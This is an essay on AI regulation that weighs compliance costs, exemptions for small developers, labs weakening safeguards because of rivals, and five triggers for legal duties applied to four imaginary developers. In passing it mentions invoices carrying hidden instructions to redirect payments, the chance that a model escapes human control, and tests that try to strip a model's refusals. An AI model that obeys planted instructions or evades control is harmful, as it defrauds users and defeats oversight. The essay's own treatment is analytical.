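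If compliance takes a large share of a startup's budget, fewer startups will enter the market and existing companies will face less competition. Many economists suspect that regulation in general has this effect. Trebbi and Zhang write in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the question has been hard to study for lack of data on individual firms. Their figures show who pays for compliance but don't measure how many startups it has prevented.

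The danger depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a high compute threshold exempts smaller developers automatically, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post about an earlier version of California's law, puts the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations in the high tens of millions. The chip rental price used earlier gives $280 million. At either price, the computing is a far greater barrier than the law. The Future Society assumes that a company invests €2 billion in a model of that size, and such a company won't abandon the model over €1.4 million of compliance work.

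Rules that cover many ordinary uses of software are a more serious threat to small companies. California's water regulator warned that AB 1018 could apply to Excel workbooks. If the estimate of $2–6 million over ten years is right, a 20-person firm would spend $200,000–600,000 a year, or two to six salaries of $100,000.

Duties on open-weight release could also reduce competition, even if they applied only to very capable models. Tse and colleagues list lower barriers to entry among the benefits of open weights, since other companies can build on them without paying to train their own models. A rule that stopped Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their weights would remove some of the frontier labs' cheapest competitors. Lawmakers therefore have reason to be careful when a frontier lab recommends such a rule, though the lab's commercial interest doesn't make the danger it describes any less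 real.

### Can an exemption weaken safeguards elsewhere?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best case for regulating only the largest developers. It counts five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If the most dangerous abilities exist only in those firms' models, attackers gain nothing by switching to an exempt developer's models.

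Attackers gain from switching to an exempt developer's model if it is nearly as good as the frontier labs' models. The frontier labs may then decide that their own safeguards achieve little. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 companies with safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account when judging their own risks. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

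OpenAI's framework had the most detailed conditions. If a rival released a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's framework at the time let the company lower its safeguards if its own contribution to the risk would be small, but committed it to pressing the US government for regulation. Anthropic has since replaced that version, but Anterola and colleagues note that the new one still describes safety as "a collective action problem".

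The labs' reasoning is easy to understand. If anyone can download a model that writes exploits, refusing to write them annoys customers and may protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues explain that the total risk of misuse stays the same only under several conditions:

- Attackers know about the more permissive model.
- They can switch to it easily, although a large open-weight model takes more hardware and skill to run than a chatbot does.
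- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. The reasoning is even weaker for the risk that a model escapes human control. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. A lab would also find it hard to verify a rival's safeguards, some of which may be confidential.

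Small concessions can add up. If ten companies loosen their safeguards one after another, and each accepts a 5% increase in the total risk because it seems minor, the total rises by 63%. Courts might discourage some of this, since a lab that recognised a danger and later weakened its protection could be liable for the resulting harm even if its rivals behaved no better.

It's unclear whether labs have already weakened safeguards for this reason. Williams and colleagues studied what the frameworks permit, not how companies have used them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or circumvented its safety commitments over the past two years. Competition among the three could explain that even without pressure from smaller rivals.

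Only a capable rival can lead a frontier lab to weaken its safeguards. No frontier lab will drop its biology filters because a 20-person firm sells an invoice reader without them. Exempting such small firms is safe in this respect, but exempting near-frontier challengers might weaken protection at companies with far more users.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold that would apply to every company with a sufficiently capable model, though any company could set a stricter one. The labs' current thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm it would add, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. But a common threshold is difficult to set. The values Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks are illustrative,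 and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

### Five triggers for legal duties

Lawmakers could decide which developers to cover based on revenue, training compute, measured model capability, number of users or the irreversible release of model weights. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the trigger that fits the law's purpose, then checking when a developer would know the trigger applies and whether outsiders could verify that it does.

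| Trigger | Duties that suit it | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or spending | Safety framework, security, protection for whistleblowers | Before training | Usually, from the company's accounts |
| Training compute | Notice to a regulator, basic tests | Before training | With help from the computing provider |
| Measured capability | Outside evaluation, safeguards against the measured danger | During or after training | Yes, if they can test the model |
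| Number of users | Monitoring, complaint handling, incident reports | After release | Partly, but not for downloaded copies |
| Irreversible release | Tampering tests and a safety review before publication | Before release | Yes |

Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise exempt themselves. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether it applied to them. When a company published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was exempt or ignoring the law.

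A revenue threshold is simple to apply, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues consider general measures of company size mostly undesirable for AI, and give DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. Such measures can also cover a huge retailer or bank that is only experimenting with AI. A revenue threshold would also miss a startup that has $2 billion from investors but no product yet, and therefore no revenue.

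Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid that problem by counting spending on AI research and development. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on it in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They want to regulate companies instead of models because some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method, for instance, or miss an employee who is sabotaging its security. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if management fails, unlike a drug, which doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A company's spending also changes more slowly than its technology, so lawmakers would have to update the spending threshold less often.

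This is a good argument for company-wide duties at the frontier labs, but a less convincing one for exempting everyone else. Z.ai, for example, might well fall below the $1 billion threshold despite GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could combine several triggers.

Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly used too little compute to fall under SB 1047. Compute is also hard to count, because lawmakers must decide whether to include failed training runs and the compute that another model used to generate training data. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply, and Ansari takes a similar view.

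Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, at least for misuse. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by their dangerous abilities and keep the definition up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a bad test result brings new duties, developers have a reason not to test. A law could reduce that problem by requiring a standard test of every model above a modest compute threshold, or by letting a public body run the test. However, good tests don't yet exist for every danger, particularly in biology.

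Of the five triggers, the number of users works best for addressing accidents, because the harm grows with exposure. It works poorly for rare disasters, which a single user can cause. It also comes late, since a developer learns how many users its product has only after release.

A trigger based on irreversible release would apply when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. That is the last point when testing can change the outcome, and anyone can see whether the weights have been published. Used alone, this trigger would cover every student who uploads a tiny model. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier for this reason, but that limit leaves out specialised biological models.

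### Four developers and the duties they would owe

The table applies the five triggers to four imaginary developers. It assumes thresholds of $500 million in revenue, 10²⁵ training operations and a million users.

| Developer | Revenue | Training compute | Measured capability | Users | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-person firm that tunes a model to read invoices | No | No | Possibly, because of the original model | No | Only if it publishes its version |
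| Companion app with a million young users | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 300-person lab that releases near-frontier weights | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Unknown for downloads | Yes |
| University group that releases a genome model | Depends whose revenue counts | No | Only on specialised tests | No | Yes |

The invoice firm should have very light duties, and most of the triggers give that result. But if the model it started with is good at hacking, the tuned version may be too, so a capability trigger could make the firm pay for an outside cyber evaluation even though it added no dangerous ability. A compute trigger would have a similar problem if it counted the original developer's training run as the firm's own. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by counting only the capabilities and compute the firm adds.

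The invoice firm still has a security problem, because invoices come from strangers and may contain hidden instructions to change a payment. Its customers can require tests for this in their contracts. Ansari describes research on companies that adapt other developers' models. It recommends starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer, and that order makes sense here. If the firm publishes its tuned weights, any duties triggered by the release should go no further than repeating the original refusal tests and naming the original model.

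Four of the five triggers fail for the companion app. Its revenue may be only a few tens of millions of dollars, it probably retrained someone else's model, and it would do badly on tests of hacking or virology. A trigger based on the number of users would impose the duties the app needs: monitoring conversations for signs of crisis, handling complaints and reporting serious incidents. But an app with 50,000 lonely teenagers would not be covered, while a homework tool with a million users might have to set up a crisis service it rarely needs. A duty tied to the type of product, like California's rules for companion chatbots, works better because it applies from the first user.

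The companion app also shows the limits of the cost argument. Staff who watch accounts at all hours are a heavy expense for a small company, but an exemption would leave teenagers unprotected from the same risk. If the company can't afford to protect a million young users, it could restrict the service to adults or admit fewer people, and lawmakers could let it choose.

The near-frontier lab is the clearest case for heavier duties despite its size. A revenue trigger would probably not cover it, and a user trigger would count people who use its own service but not those who run downloaded copies. The capability and release triggers together would require an outside evaluation, an attempt to remove the model's refusals, and a review before publication. A compute trigger might also require the lab to notify the regulator months earlier, which would give public testers time to prepare. CAISI's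 assessment of GLM-5.2 came too late to affect its release.

Cost is a weak objection in this case, since The Future Society estimated compliance at 0.42% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. Delay and lost openness are stronger objections, because defenders also use these models and a review with no deadline could become a ban. A short, fixed testing period, extended only if testers found a specific danger, would limit that harm. Enforcing it against a lab in another country would still be difficult.

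The genome model shows how badly general triggers fit specialised science, where revenue is almost meaningless as a test. A group of ten researchers could have the same duties as OpenAI if a law counts the whole university's income, including tuition and perhaps a hospital, but no duties if it counts only the group's own income. New York avoids the question by exempting accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The exemption protects a great deal of harmless work, but it applies regardless of what a model can do.

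Triggers based on compute or users would also miss the genome model. Epoch AI found that data seems to limit progress in biological models more than compute does, so lowering the compute threshold wouldn't reliably catch the dangerous ones. A capability trigger would need tests designed for biology, such as a test of whether the model can predict which mutations help a virus spread.

A release trigger would apply to both the genome model and a harmless model of wheat genes. Their training data could distinguish them. Of the 1,009 models for which Epoch AI had information on training data, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Other models will have been trained on viral sequences from elsewhere, but asking whether the data include viruses that infect people would still spare most groups a full review.

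For the groups that answer yes, suitable duties would be a review by biosecurity experts and a written decision about what to release. The developers of Evo 2 reported filtering its training data and assessing its risks before release, so an academic-style project can do this work. Others can cheaply undo the filtering once the weights are public, so a group with an especially worrying model could share the weights only with researchers it has checked, or keep them and run the model for those researchers. Either option would slow some legitimate research, and the university would need someone to handle the requests.
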